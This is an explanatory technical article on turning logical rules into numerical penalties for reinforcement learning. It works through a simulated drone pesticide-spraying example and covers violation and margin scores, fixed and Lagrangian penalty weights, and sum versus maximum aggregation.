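# Encoding logical constraints as numerical penalties in reinforcement learning

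## Logical requirements and numerical rewards: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller receives a numerical reward after each action and changes its behaviour to increase the total. But much of what people want from a controller is not expressed as a number. For example, a machine must finish one job before it starts the next, or if one region receives a lot of some resource, the operator may have to give another region enough. Designers who want a learning system to respect such rules usually translate them into penalties, which they subtract from the reward when the system breaks a rule. This translation involves several choices, and some of them change which rule the system learns.

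### The learning problem

A crop-spraying task from *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the basic terms. In it, a simulated drone is trained to spread pesticide over farmland in Saskatchewan, represented as a 50-by-50 grid with five marked fields. The agent is the program that flies the drone. The state is the information the agent has at a given moment, here the drone's position and velocity, and an action is an adjustment to the drone's motion. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, an action or a set of probabilities over actions. Training consists of changing the policy. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run.

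The reward is the number that follows each step. In this task it is −0.1/(1 + v), where v is the drone's speed, so the reward is −0.1 per step when the drone hovers and close to zero when it flies fast. The drone releases pesticide at a constant rate, so slow flight uses more of it. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Often each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so later rewards count for a little less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Standard training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over trajectories.

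With nothing but this reward, the best policy is to rush across the farm. Zhang and colleagues' unconstrained agent finished its run in 800 steps, while an agent that gave each field its minimum needed at least 900. Hence the constrained problem: maximise the expected return subject to limits on other quantities. In its most common form, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it, each step has a cost c as well as a reward, and the designer asks for

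maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ ξ,

where π is the policy, V_r its expected total reward, V_c its expected total cost and ξ the limit.

In the drone example, the amount of pesticide each field receives must be limited. The drone sprays at a constant rate, so this amount is proportional to the time it spends over the field. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure a field's expected density, which is the average time a policy spends there. Their definition includes a discount, but their experiments use the undiscounted sum, so a density of 800 can represent 800 units of pesticide.

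### And, or, not, if-then

An atomic constraint is an elementary requirement that compares one measured quantity with a threshold, such as "field 3 receives at least 800 units". The quantity may be a weighted sum of deliveries, which allows comparisons between fields. Reversing the signs turns an "at least" constraint into an "at most" constraint, so requiring a delivery to be at least 800 is the same as requiring its negative to be at most −800.

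Atomic requirements can be joined into larger ones. A conjunction ("and") holds when all its parts hold. A disjunction ("or") holds when at least one of its parts, called alternatives, holds. Disjunctions arise when two things must not overlap. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Scheduling of Chemical Production Processes*, Mowbray, Zhang and Del Rio Chanona (2022) describe a plant in which one processing unit cannot handle two tasks at once, so either the first task must start after the second has finished, or the second must start after the first has finished.

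Negation ("not") reverses a requirement. The remaining connective, "if P then Q", fails only when P is true and Q is false, so it means the same as "not P, or Q".

The running example is a rule of this type that Zhang and colleagues set for the drone: if field 2 receives more than 300 units, field 3 must receive at least 800. It can be rewritten as "field 2 receives at most 300 units, or field 3 receives at least 800". The rewritten rule needs no "not", because "not more than 300" means "at most 300".

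A hypothetical trial policy delivers 450 units to field 2 and 500 to field 3. It breaks the rule because both alternatives fail. "Field 2 at most 300" is violated by 150 units, and "field 3 at least 800" by 300.

Rules with more parts can nest these connectives in many ways, and it helps to put them into one of two standard shapes. Conjunctive normal form is an "and" of "or"s; disjunctive normal form is an "or" of "and"s. Another of the spraying tasks shows the conversion. If fields 1, 3 and 4 cannot all receive 300 units, two crops must receive equal amounts. Write A₁, A₃ and A₄ for the three minimums and E for the equal split. Then:

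- The rule as stated: if not (A₁ and A₃ and A₄), then E.
- As an "or" of "and"s: (A₁ and A₃ and A₄) or E.
- As an "and" of "or"s: (A₁ or E) and (A₃ or E) and (A₄ or E).

The last two lines agree in every case. If E holds, all three brackets hold; if E does not hold, each bracket requires its own minimum to be met. An "or" of "and"s lists the complete ways of complying, which helps a designer who wants to pick one. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm takes an "and" of "or"s as input. Converting an "and" of "or"s into an "or" of "and"s can make it much longer, since ten two-way choices that must all hold can expand into as many as 1,024 combinations.

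### Two sign conventions

The trial policy either meets a logical requirement or fails it, but learning also requires a measure of how far it misses. Two common measures are the violation and the margin. The violation is zero when the requirement holds and grows with the distance from meeting it. The margin is positive when the requirement holds and negative when it fails. For "x is at most 300", the margin is 300 − x and the violation is max(0, x − 300). If field 2 received 250 units, its margin would be 50 and its violation 0.

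| | Violation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement holds | 0 | positive |
| Requirement fails | positive | negative |
| Field 2 at most 300, with 450 delivered | 150 | −150 |
| Field 3 at least 800, with 500 delivered | 300 | −300 |
| "Or" | minimum | maximum |
| The running rule | min(150, 300) = 150 | max(−150, −300) = −150 |
| "And" | maximum or sum | minimum |
| If both parts had to hold | 300 (maximum) or 450 (sum) | −300 |
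| "Not" | rewrite the requirement first | reverse the sign |

A requirement's violation is 0 whether the requirement holds comfortably or only just, so the violation of the opposite requirement can't be calculated from it. The designer therefore has to push every "not" inward until it reaches a comparison, as with "at most 300" above.

Papers use both conventions, and hybrids of them. In *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023) compare several systems that turn formulas into training losses. One of these, DL2, originally scored truth as 0 and falsehood as a positive number, but they reversed its sign to match the others. The system they take from signal temporal logic, a logic for requirements about time, scores truth above zero and falsehood below it. Zhang and colleagues use "violation degree" for a number that is positive when a constraint fails and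 falls below zero when it holds, which makes it a margin with the sign reversed.

This difference in notation can change which rule the code enforces. Suppose a better policy delivers 450 units to field 2 and 900 to field 3, so that the rule holds. The violations are 150 and 0, and their minimum is correctly 0. A programmer who copies "or is a maximum" from a paper that uses margins gets 150 instead, and penalises a policy that complies. The code runs without an error, but it now requires both parts of the rule to hold.

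The two normal forms always give the same penalty when "and" is a maximum, but they can give different penalties when it is a sum. Suppose that, in the equal-split rule, each of the three minimums has a violation of 100 and the equal split has a violation of 150. With maxima, both forms score 100. With sums, the "or" of "and"s gives min(100 + 100 + 100, 150) = 150, while the "and" of "or"s gives 100 + 100 + 100 = 300, twice the penalty for a formula with the same meaning.

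### Each step, each trajectory, or the average

We must also choose whether a requirement applies to every step, to a total over each trajectory, or to the average over trajectories. A speed limit applies at every step. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates a limit on a trajectory's total with an electric car that must use less energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. The limit on V_c applies only to the average over trajectories. Wachi and colleagues count seven formulations in common use, which differ mostly in this choice and in whether the limit concerns an average or must hold with probability 1.

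For ceilings, the first two levels are closely related. Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on a trajectory's total can be turned into a limit on each step by tracking the remaining budget. For example, the car may use no more charge on its next stretch of road than remains in the battery. The argument requires nonnegative costs. It applies to a ceiling such as field 2's, but not to a floor such as field 3's, which a run may meet only at its last step.

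The gap between single trajectories and the average is much wider. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the standard caveat that a limit on expected cost does not guarantee that every run stays within it. For example, a policy that gives field 2 nothing in half its runs and 600 units in the other half meets a limit of "at most 300" on average, but breaks it whenever it delivers 600.

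When the rule contains an "or", the error can also go the other way. Suppose half the runs deliver 700 units to field 2 and 800 to field 3, and the other half deliver nothing to either. Every run satisfies the running rule, either because field 3 gets its 800 or because field 2 stays under 300. But the averages, 350 and 400, violate it. This cannot happen with an atomic constraint of the kind used here, because if every delivery is on the right side of a threshold, the average is too. So for disjunctions, neither checking each run nor checking the averages is always stricter.

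Limits on averages can still yield guarantees about individual runs if the designer chooses the cost for that purpose. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs such a cost for runs of T + 1 steps, where the probability of ever entering an unsafe state must not exceed δ. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1), and each safe step has a cost of −δ/(T + 1). Without discounting, the total cost of a run is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. Keeping the average total at or below zero therefore keeps the average number of unsafe steps at or below δ, and the share of runs with any unsafe step cannot exceed that average. However, a policy can meet the limit on probability and still violate the limit on average cost. With δ at 5 percent, a policy that spends 100 steps in unsafe states in one run out of 100 averages one unsafe step per run, which violates the cost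 limit even though 99 percent of its runs are safe.

Averages are poorly suited to a requirement that something must never happen. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, point out that it is hard to find a threshold on total or expected cost that ensures no visit to an unsafe state. Demanding compliance with probability 1 is safer but, as Wachi and colleagues note, usually reduces reward. Zhang and colleagues score the spraying rule on averages, and the trial policy's 450 and 500 units are also averages.

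### Why penalties

Standard learning algorithms accept one number per step. Murphy discusses the idea behind this, the "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single scalar signal. Whether that is true depends on what one counts as a goal. Mowbray and colleagues observe that in practice the framework has no separate place for a constraint. To account for one, the designer can multiply the violation by a penalty weight and subtract the result from the reward. An ordinary algorithm can then train on the difference. The weight may be fixed, or it may be a Lagrange multiplier, which is adjusted during training.

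*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) objects to encoding constraints as penalties. It argues that whether an action is permitted is a fixed fact, whereas rewards are noisy, and that learning suffers when the two are combined in one signal. Where a rule forbids identifiable actions, the alternative is action masking, which sets the probability of each forbidden action to practically zero before the agent chooses. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compared the two methods in a small strategy game. A well-chosen penalty matched masking on the smallest map, but on the largest, the masked agents reached a return of 40 and the penalised agents never averaged more than 0.5.

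The two methods can be combined. Mowbray and colleagues enforce a plant's operating rules directly wherever the current state determines which tasks are allowed, and penalise violations of the other rules. The spraying rule mostly calls for a penalty. A mask could stop the drone from spraying field 2 once the field had received 300 units, but that would impose one alternative and exclude every policy that sprays field 2 heavily and satisfies the other alternative by giving field 3 its 800 units.

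## Scoring one requirement and setting the strength of its penalty

To build a penalty for the spraying rule, the designer starts with the rule's two comparisons. They must decide what number "field 2 receives at most 300 units" should produce when the field receives 100, 310 or 900 units, and then how much reward that number should cancel. The first decision mostly affects how easily the agent learns, while the second can determine whether it obeys the rule at all.

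### Four scores for one comparison

The simplest score is an indicator, which is 1 when the requirement fails and 0 when it holds. The violation and the margin also measure distance from the threshold. A normalised score maps a measure to the range from 0 to 1, for example by dividing the violation by the threshold and capping the result at 1.

| Delivered to field 2 (limit 300) | 900 | 310 | 290 | 100 |
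|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Violation | 600 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin | −600 | −10 | 10 | 200 |
| Normalised violation | 1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

An indicator is easy to program, because it needs only a detector for the unwanted event. Its average is also easy to interpret, because it is the share of the time in which the event occurs. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which concerns video-game characters, restricts all its cost functions to indicators for these reasons. A designer who dislikes needless jumping can limit it to 10 percent of the time, without guessing how large the penalty for each jump should be.

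But an indicator is flat on both sides of the threshold. Cutting field 2's delivery from 900 units to 400 is a large improvement, but the score stays at 1. If the indicator applies to each run and the runs vary, a policy near the threshold gets some guidance, since a small change to the policy alters the share of runs that fail. A policy far from the threshold fails in every run and gets none. The spraying rule applies to average deliveries, so its indicator gives guidance only at the threshold itself.

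Above 300 units, each unit less delivered to field 2 lowers the violation by one, whether the delivery is 900 units or 310. Below 300, the violation is zero and the agent can focus on maximizing its reward. The drawback is that the most rewarding policy often delivers right at the limit, where a small error in estimating the delivery puts it over the limit.

The margin keeps changing below the limit too, so a penalty based on it rewards the agent for slack. A small reward for slack gives the policy a safety buffer, but too large a one, according to *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), produces agents that stay deep inside the permitted region and never reach their goal. The paper proposes a penalty that rises in proportion to the violation but levels off on the safe side. With the standard setting, 3 units of slack give a bonus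 of 0.95 and 5 units give 0.99, so the agent gains almost nothing from the last two.

Normalised scores limit how much any one requirement can contribute, however badly the agent breaks it, but they give less guidance far from the threshold. In the table's version, every delivery above 600 units scores 1, so reducing a delivery from 900 to 700 doesn't change the score. An S-shaped curve has a milder form of this problem because it is almost flat far from the threshold. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) also divides the violation by the limit and caps the result, but uses it to set how strongly the algorithm corrects an unsafe policy. Dividing by the limit allows the same settings to be kept when the limit changes.

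### Negation and units

Reversing the sign of a requirement's margin negates the requirement, except when the delivery is exactly at the threshold. If field 2 receives 250 units, "field 2 at most 300" has a margin of 50 and "field 2 more than 300" has a margin of −50. At exactly 300 units, both margins are 0.

A violation of 0 does not show how far the value is from the threshold, so it cannot be reversed this way. Subtracting from 1 correctly reverses an indicator, but not a normalised violation. At 450 units, for example, the normalised violation is 0.5, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 would penalise a policy for missing "more than 300", which it meets. Subtraction from 1 does work for an S-shaped score that equals 0.5 at the threshold, provided that the program also treats 0.5, not 0, as the dividing line.

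Units begin to matter when a formula compares two scores. The trial policy misses the alternative for field 2 by 150 units and the one for field 3 by 300, so the minimum selects field 2, and the agent learns to spray it less. Dividing each violation by its threshold gives 150/300 = 0.5 for field 2 and 300/800 = 0.375 for field 3, so the minimum selects field 3, and the agent learns to spray it more. Either change can satisfy the rule, but the division determines which one the agent learns, and the programmer may have added it only for tidiness. When one requirement is in litres and another in metres per second, they have no natural common scale, so the designer has to decide how many litres matter as much as one metre per second.

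### How large a fixed weight must be

Suppose breaking a rule earns an agent a reward of 10 with a violation score of 3, and obeying it earns 4. With a penalty weight w, breaking the rule is worth 10 − 3w. Obeying is better when 10 − 3w < 4, so w must exceed 2. With a weight of 1, breaking the rule still nets 7, more than the 4 for obeying, and further training only makes the agent better at breaking it.

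The required weight depends on the score. With an indicator, the weight would have to be above 6 here, while 0.02 would be enough if the violation were recorded in units a hundred times smaller. In the spraying task, the reward lies between −0.1 and 0 at each step, so over 900 steps no policy can gain more than 90 by breaking the rule. A weight of 1 per unit gives the trial policy's violation of 150 a penalty larger than any such gain. The same weight on a normalised violation of 0.5 would hardly affect training.

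Agents can also break a rule slightly. Suppose that for every violation x from 0 to 3 there is a policy that earns 4 + 2x. Subtracting a penalty of wx, proportional to the violation, makes this policy worth 4 + (2 − w)x. For any weight w above 2, the best choice is x = 0, which satisfies the constraint. Optimisation researchers call such a penalty exact.

With a quadratic penalty, the policy is instead worth 4 + 2x − wx², which is highest at x = 1/w once w is at least 1/3. A weight of 1 leaves a violation of 1, a weight of 10 leaves 0.1 and a weight of 100 leaves 0.01. No finite weight removes the violation entirely, because squaring makes the penalty for a small enough violation less than the reward it brings. The proportional penalty avoids this because it has a kink at the threshold, so it subtracts w per unit for even the smallest violation.

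Belouadah and colleagues state that smooth penalties such as the quadratic typically need an unbounded weight to match the constrained problem, while certain non-smooth penalties match it exactly at a finite weight if the problem is regular enough. That weight must be at least the Lagrange multiplier at the solution, which is the extra reward gained from one more unit of allowance (here, 2). *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) relies on this condition in control problems. Quadratic penalties remain in use because their slope changes smoothly. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) uses one in its main method, but describes the exact penalty as preferable for analysing problems that are not smooth to begin with.

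*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the penalty weight has to exceed the largest multiplier, which nobody knows in advance. Choosing an enormous weight doesn't solve this, because the algorithm trains on an approximation whose error gets out of control if the weight is too large.

Another part of the trouble lies in the neural network that predicts future reward. A large penalty creates a cliff at the threshold, and a network that fits the cliff badly also misjudges the permitted states next to it. Yoo, Zavala and Lee (2020), in *A Dynamic Penalty Function Approach for Constraint-Handling in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated vehicle with limits on its position and speed. They trained 100 agents with each of three penalties:

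| Penalty | Agents that kept within the limits | Agents that also achieved a low running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator × 20 | 82 | 42 |
| Violation × 20 | 62 | 48 |
| Violation × a weight growing from 0.05 to 20 | 93 | 83 |

The growing weight doubled each time the network's error fell below 30 percent of its maximum, so the network learned a gentle slope before it had to fit a steep one. The indicator penalty kept more agents within the limits than the constant-weight violation penalty did, but almost half of those agents performed poorly. The experiment used one small task and one learning algorithm, so the ranking of the first two penalties may not carry over to other tasks.

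Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, lower the weight instead. They start with a high weight and multiply it by 0.95 whenever every recent run stayed within the cost limit, down to a fixed minimum. Their penalty applies to single runs. The agent observes the cost it has accumulated so far and is penalized only if the total exceeds the limit. They prove that a finite weight is enough to meet the limit on average, while an infinite weight rules out every run that exceeds the limit.

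When a run exceeds the limit, the basic version by Jiang and colleagues penalizes its whole accumulated cost. If field 2's ceiling worked this way, delivering the 301st unit would trigger a penalty for all 301. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this puts a sharp jump into the reward, which the agent's value estimates then have to fit. Jiang and colleagues also offer a version that penalizes only the excess, so the penalty starts from zero at the limit.

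### Why fixed weights are hard to tune

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of a fixed penalty weight on eight standard safety tasks. They tried 25 weights from 0.1 to 10, with ten training runs for each. Raising the weight lowered costs. It also lowered returns, with small exceptions on two tasks. The best weight varied between tasks, and within a task it varied with the cost limit. They had rescaled the training signal so that a weight of 1 always balanced reward against cost, so differences in units can't explain this variation.

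Designers therefore choose the weight by trial and error. For its fixed-weight comparison, *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000. It then picks the weight that gives the fewest violations without clearly reducing the return, which was 0.3 in one environment and 1 in another. This procedure prioritizes the return, so an agent trained with the chosen weight may still exceed the limit.

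Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed weight is the wrong tool for a non-negotiable requirement. They point out that a designer can specify the requirement directly with a limit, whereas a weight only sets how violations trade off against the main objective, and someone can relax the requirement by lowering the weight and describing the change as tuning. They also give an example in which no weight works. The task is to minimise a loss cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.6, the best permitted point has a loss of 0.8.

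If the designer minimises cos x + w sin x, the left end of the range scores 1, the right end scores w, and the best permitted point scores 0.8 + 0.6w. One of the ends always scores lower than that point. The minimum is at the right end when w is below 1, which breaks the limit, and at the left end when w is above 1, which leaves the whole allowance unused.

Their argument concerns a weight on the restricted quantity itself. They explicitly exempt penalties on the violation, and the same example shows why. If the penalty is w × max(0, sin x − 0.6), the right end scores 0.4w and the best permitted point scores 0.8, so the minimum is at the correct point for every weight above 2.

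### Adjusting the weight during training

Many current methods let the training process set the weight. They use the excess, V_c − ξ, which is positive when the average cost is over the limit and negative when there is slack. The Lagrangian combines it with the return:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − ξ), with λ ≥ 0.

The policy changes to make L larger, and the multiplier λ changes to make it smaller. If the policy is over the limit, raising λ lowers L indefinitely. If the policy has slack, L is lowest at λ = 0, where the penalty disappears. A policy can therefore score well against every λ only if it respects the limit. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(V_c − ξ), so a downhill step of size η, stopped at zero, gives the update:

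new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (V_c − ξ)).

The excess must keep its sign in this formula. With the one-sided violation in its place, the weight could rise but never fall.

The two policies from before can illustrate the update if the one that obeys the rule has 1 unit of slack. Breaking the rule is worth 10 − 3λ, and obeying it is worth 4 + λ because the Lagrangian adds λ times the slack. The two values are equal at λ = 1.5. In this example, λ starts at 0, the step size is 0.4, and the agent switches to the better policy in every round.

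| Round | λ | Breaking: 10 − 3λ | Obeying: 4 + λ | Excess of the better policy | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 6.4 | −1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4 | 6 | −1 | 1.6 |

In round 5 the agent obeys again and λ falls to 1.2, low enough that breaking the rule is once more the better choice. From then on the agent breaks the rule in one round out of four, and λ never converges.

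The update takes a few lines of code. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a library for safe reinforcement learning, gives an example with a cost limit of 25, an initial multiplier of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035. By the formula above, an average cost of 50 would raise the multiplier to 0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876. The library then divides the combined reward and cost signal by λ + 1, which keeps a large multiplier from inflating the policy's updates. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, from a similar library, warns that the results depend heavily on the initial multiplier and the step size, and that high values can lead to low reward and low values to violations.

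The designer still has to tune the multiplier's step size, but this may be easier than tuning a fixed weight. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent. They tried the same 20 values, spanning six orders of magnitude, as fixed weights and as step sizes. None of the weights brought the average within one percentage point of the target, while 15 of the step sizes did. The adjusted multiplier reached 84 percent accuracy at the target, compared with 74 percent for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. The multiplier is also harder to control in reinforcement learning, which has delays that classification lacks.

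### Lag and oscillation

Unlike the agent in the table, which switches policies at once, a real agent needs many updates to change its behaviour, and the multiplier keeps changing in the meantime. In an experiment in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), it took about 382,000 practice runs for the multiplier to cross the value at which the policy should have switched, and the policy switched some 8,000 runs later. By then the multiplier had overshot, and it had to come all the way down again before the penalty eased.

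Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, described the problem in the language of control engineering. The multiplier is a running sum of past excesses, and a controller that reacts only to such a sum tends to overshoot. They added one term that responds to the present excess and another that responds to a rise in cost:

λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × recent rise in cost).

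The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this approach with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and treats both the plain update and the three-term update as special cases.

Whether the extra terms help depends on the task. Spoor and colleagues compared the plain update with a controller that used K_P and K_I but set K_D to zero. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the plain update ended with a cost of 9.1 and the controller with 27.5. On another, with a limit of 25, both met the limit and the controller earned the higher return. The comparison used only one setting of the constants, so better tuning might change these results.

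*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a cause of instability unrelated to delay. For a fixed policy, L is linear in λ, so the best multiplier jumps from zero to its largest permitted value as the cost crosses the limit, even when the cost estimate is perfect. Adding a quadratic term in λ makes the response gradual. In the simplest case, with a term (κ/2)λ², the best multiplier is the excess divided by κ. But substituting this back into L again gives a quadratic penalty, excess²/(2κ), which can leave a small violation.

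Belouadah and colleagues keep the ordinary multiplier and add a correction that acts immediately, but only while the policy is over the limit. The correction is smaller where the cost responds more strongly to changes in the policy, because a large step would overshoot there. On one navigation task, their method took an average of 3.1 training epochs to get back under the limit, compared with 7.1 for the plain update. On a hopping robot, it took 2.3 compared with 20.7. But an older method with an ordinary quadratic correction was faster on three of the nine tasks, so much of the benefit seems to come from correcting immediately.

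Multipliers can also grow without end when the agent can't meet a requirement. Ramirez and colleagues note that this growth is a useful sign that the requirement may be impossible to meet. Ubisoft limits the size of the multipliers by rescaling them so that they sum to 1. In its tests with five constraints, an agent trained with ordinary multipliers also became so cautious that it never learned to reach its goal. Adding "reach the goal" as a constraint solved this.

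A limit that must hold in every state needs more than one multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state, and adds a quadratic term for stability. Zhang and colleagues' spraying algorithm also weights its penalties state by state, and the weights depend on its random choice among alternatives.

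### When no fixed weight gives the right policy

In the worked example, mixing the two policies in the cycle is better than using either alone. An agent that breaks the rule in a quarter of its runs and obeys in the rest has an average excess of (3 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = 0, so it meets the limit on average. It earns 5.5, while constant obedience earns 4. No fixed λ makes this mixture the single best choice. The agent always breaks the rule when λ is below 1.5 and always obeys when λ is above 1.5. At exactly 1.5, every mixture is worth 5.5 after the penalty, including those that exceed the limit.

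A one-sided penalty on the average excess would select the right mixture with any weight above 1.5. But it depends on an average over runs, so it cannot be written as the fixed per-step reward that standard algorithms need.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove this with a monitoring task. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The agent solves the task by choosing between its available moves with equal probability, which makes it spend a third of its time in each place.

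Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step at the first site and λ₂ for each step at the second. If both multipliers are below 1, it spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the two sites. If the larger multiplier is above 1, the agent stays at the corresponding site forever. The correct multipliers are therefore both 1, but every policy then earns the same reward, so maximizing it doesn't determine what the agent should do.

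One solution is to make the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent practises with many different values of λ and learns a good response to each. After training, the multipliers keep changing according to the update formula, and the agent reacts to them. In the monitoring task, a site's multiplier tracks how much more time the agent needs to spend there. When this shortfall grows large enough, the agent goes to the site and stays until the multiplier has fallen. The agent solves the task through the sequence of these responses, since no single response is enough.

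The long-run averages provably meet every limit with probability 1, provided that some policy can meet them all with a margin. The average reward comes within a fixed distance of the optimum, and a smaller step size reduces that distance. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* also updates multipliers while the trained agent is in use.

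The guarantee holds only over the long run, so a drone that updated its multipliers after each flight could overspray field 2 on some flights and compensate on others. The method also assumes that all the limits must hold together, but the spraying rule requires only one of its two alternatives. Multipliers fail in that case for a different reason.

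## Requirements that must all hold: sum, maximum and smooth substitutes

Suppose the farmer wants both parts of the spraying rule to hold, so that field 2 receives at most 300 units and field 3 receives at least 800. The trial policy delivers 450 and 500, which violates the first requirement by 150 and the second by 300. The designer can penalise the sum of the two violations, 450, or the larger one, 300. The agent will make different changes depending on which penalty the designer chooses.

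### Sums and maxima

| Change to the trial policy | Violations | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 and 300 | 450 | 300 |
| Field 2 gets 100 less | 50 and 300 | 350 | 300 |
| Field 3 gets 100 more | 150 and 200 | 350 | 200 |
| Field 2 gets 150 less, field 3 gets 50 less | 0 and 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Field 2 gets 120 more, field 3 gets 100 more | 270 and 200 | 470 | 270 |

Under the sum, a unit of progress counts the same in either field, so the agent starts with whichever units are easiest to achieve. It may fix field 2 completely while field 3 gets worse, as in the fourth row. Under the maximum, only the worst violation counts. The agent gains nothing by cutting field 2's delivery alone, and it will overspray field 2 further if that helps field 3, as in the last row.

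Each violation is zero if its part holds and positive otherwise, so the sum and the maximum of the violations are each zero exactly when every part holds. The same is true of a sum in which each violation has its own positive weight. The sum and the maximum therefore agree on which policies comply and differ only in how they grade the rest.

A sum of signed margins is not sound, because slack in one field can offset a shortfall in another. If field 2 receives 100 units and field 3 receives 700, the margins are +200 and −100. Their sum is +100, which looks like success even though field 3 is short. The minimum of the margins is −100, which has the correct sign.

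The Lagrangian also adds up signed terms when there are several limits, one for each limit. Its multipliers adjust during training, so field 2's slack soon stops compensating for field 3's shortfall. If the weights on the signed margins are fixed, slack in one field can keep compensating for a shortfall in another.

The choice between sum and maximum also affects how large a fixed penalty weight must be. Suppose a requirement has two parts, and each unit of violation of either part earns the agent 2 extra units of reward. Violating both parts by x then earns 4x. The sum gives a penalty of 2wx, so any weight w above 2 deters this. The maximum gives a penalty of only wx, so w must exceed 4. With ten such parts, the sum still needs a weight of just over 2, but the maximum needs more than 20. A designer who replaces a sum with a maximum and keeps the old weight may end up with an agent that violates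 every part by the same amount.

### Shadowing

When the agent trains on the maximum, reducing field 2's delivery from 450 to 350 units leaves the penalty at 300, so the agent learns nothing from the change. This is shadowing, in which a minimum or maximum hides progress on every part except the one that determines its value. Ties make shadowing worse. If both violations are 300, improving either field alone leaves the penalty unchanged, and the agent has to find by chance a change that improves both. With ten tied parts, if a random change improves each part with probability one half, independently of the others, only one change in 1,024 improves them all.

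Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, asked whether some other operator could avoid shadowing and keep the virtues of the minimum. They work with margins, so their "and" is normally a minimum. They need to design only this one operator, since "not" reverses the sign and "or" then follows: "a or b" means the same as "not (not a and not b)". Their list of desirable properties has six entries:

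- Soundness: the score is at least zero exactly when every part holds.
- Idempotence and commutativity: parts that all have margin ρ together score ρ, and their order doesn't matter.
- Weak smoothness: the score never jumps, and its slopes change continuously except where two or more parts tie for the lowest margin.
- Shadow-lifting: when all parts have the same nonzero margin, raising any one of them raises the score.
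- Boundedness: the score lies between the lowest and the highest margin.
- Scale invariance: multiplying every margin by the same positive number multiplies the score by that number.

The minimum lacks shadow-lifting. Varnai and Dimarogonas say it also fails weak smoothness, but it meets their definition because it equals the lowest part wherever only one part is lowest.

They allow kinks at ties because they proved that no "and" operator can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. Suppose the first of two parts is exactly at its threshold and the second holds with a positive margin. Soundness makes the score negative if the first margin drops just below zero, and prevents it from being negative if that margin rises. Since the score is continuous, it must be 0 at the threshold, however large or small the second margin is. The score therefore stays at 0 as the second margin shrinks to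 zero, so its slope in the second margin is zero at the point where both margins are 0. By symmetry, its slope in the first margin is also zero there. For a smooth function, raising both margins to a tiny ε would then leave the score at 0, apart from terms much smaller than ε, but idempotence requires a score of exactly ε.

An operator can have all six properties on the list, but its score must then sometimes fall when a part improves. Suppose one margin stays at −1 while the other rises from −1. The score starts at −1 by idempotence and rises because of shadow-lifting, but it must return to −1 as the second margin grows without limit.

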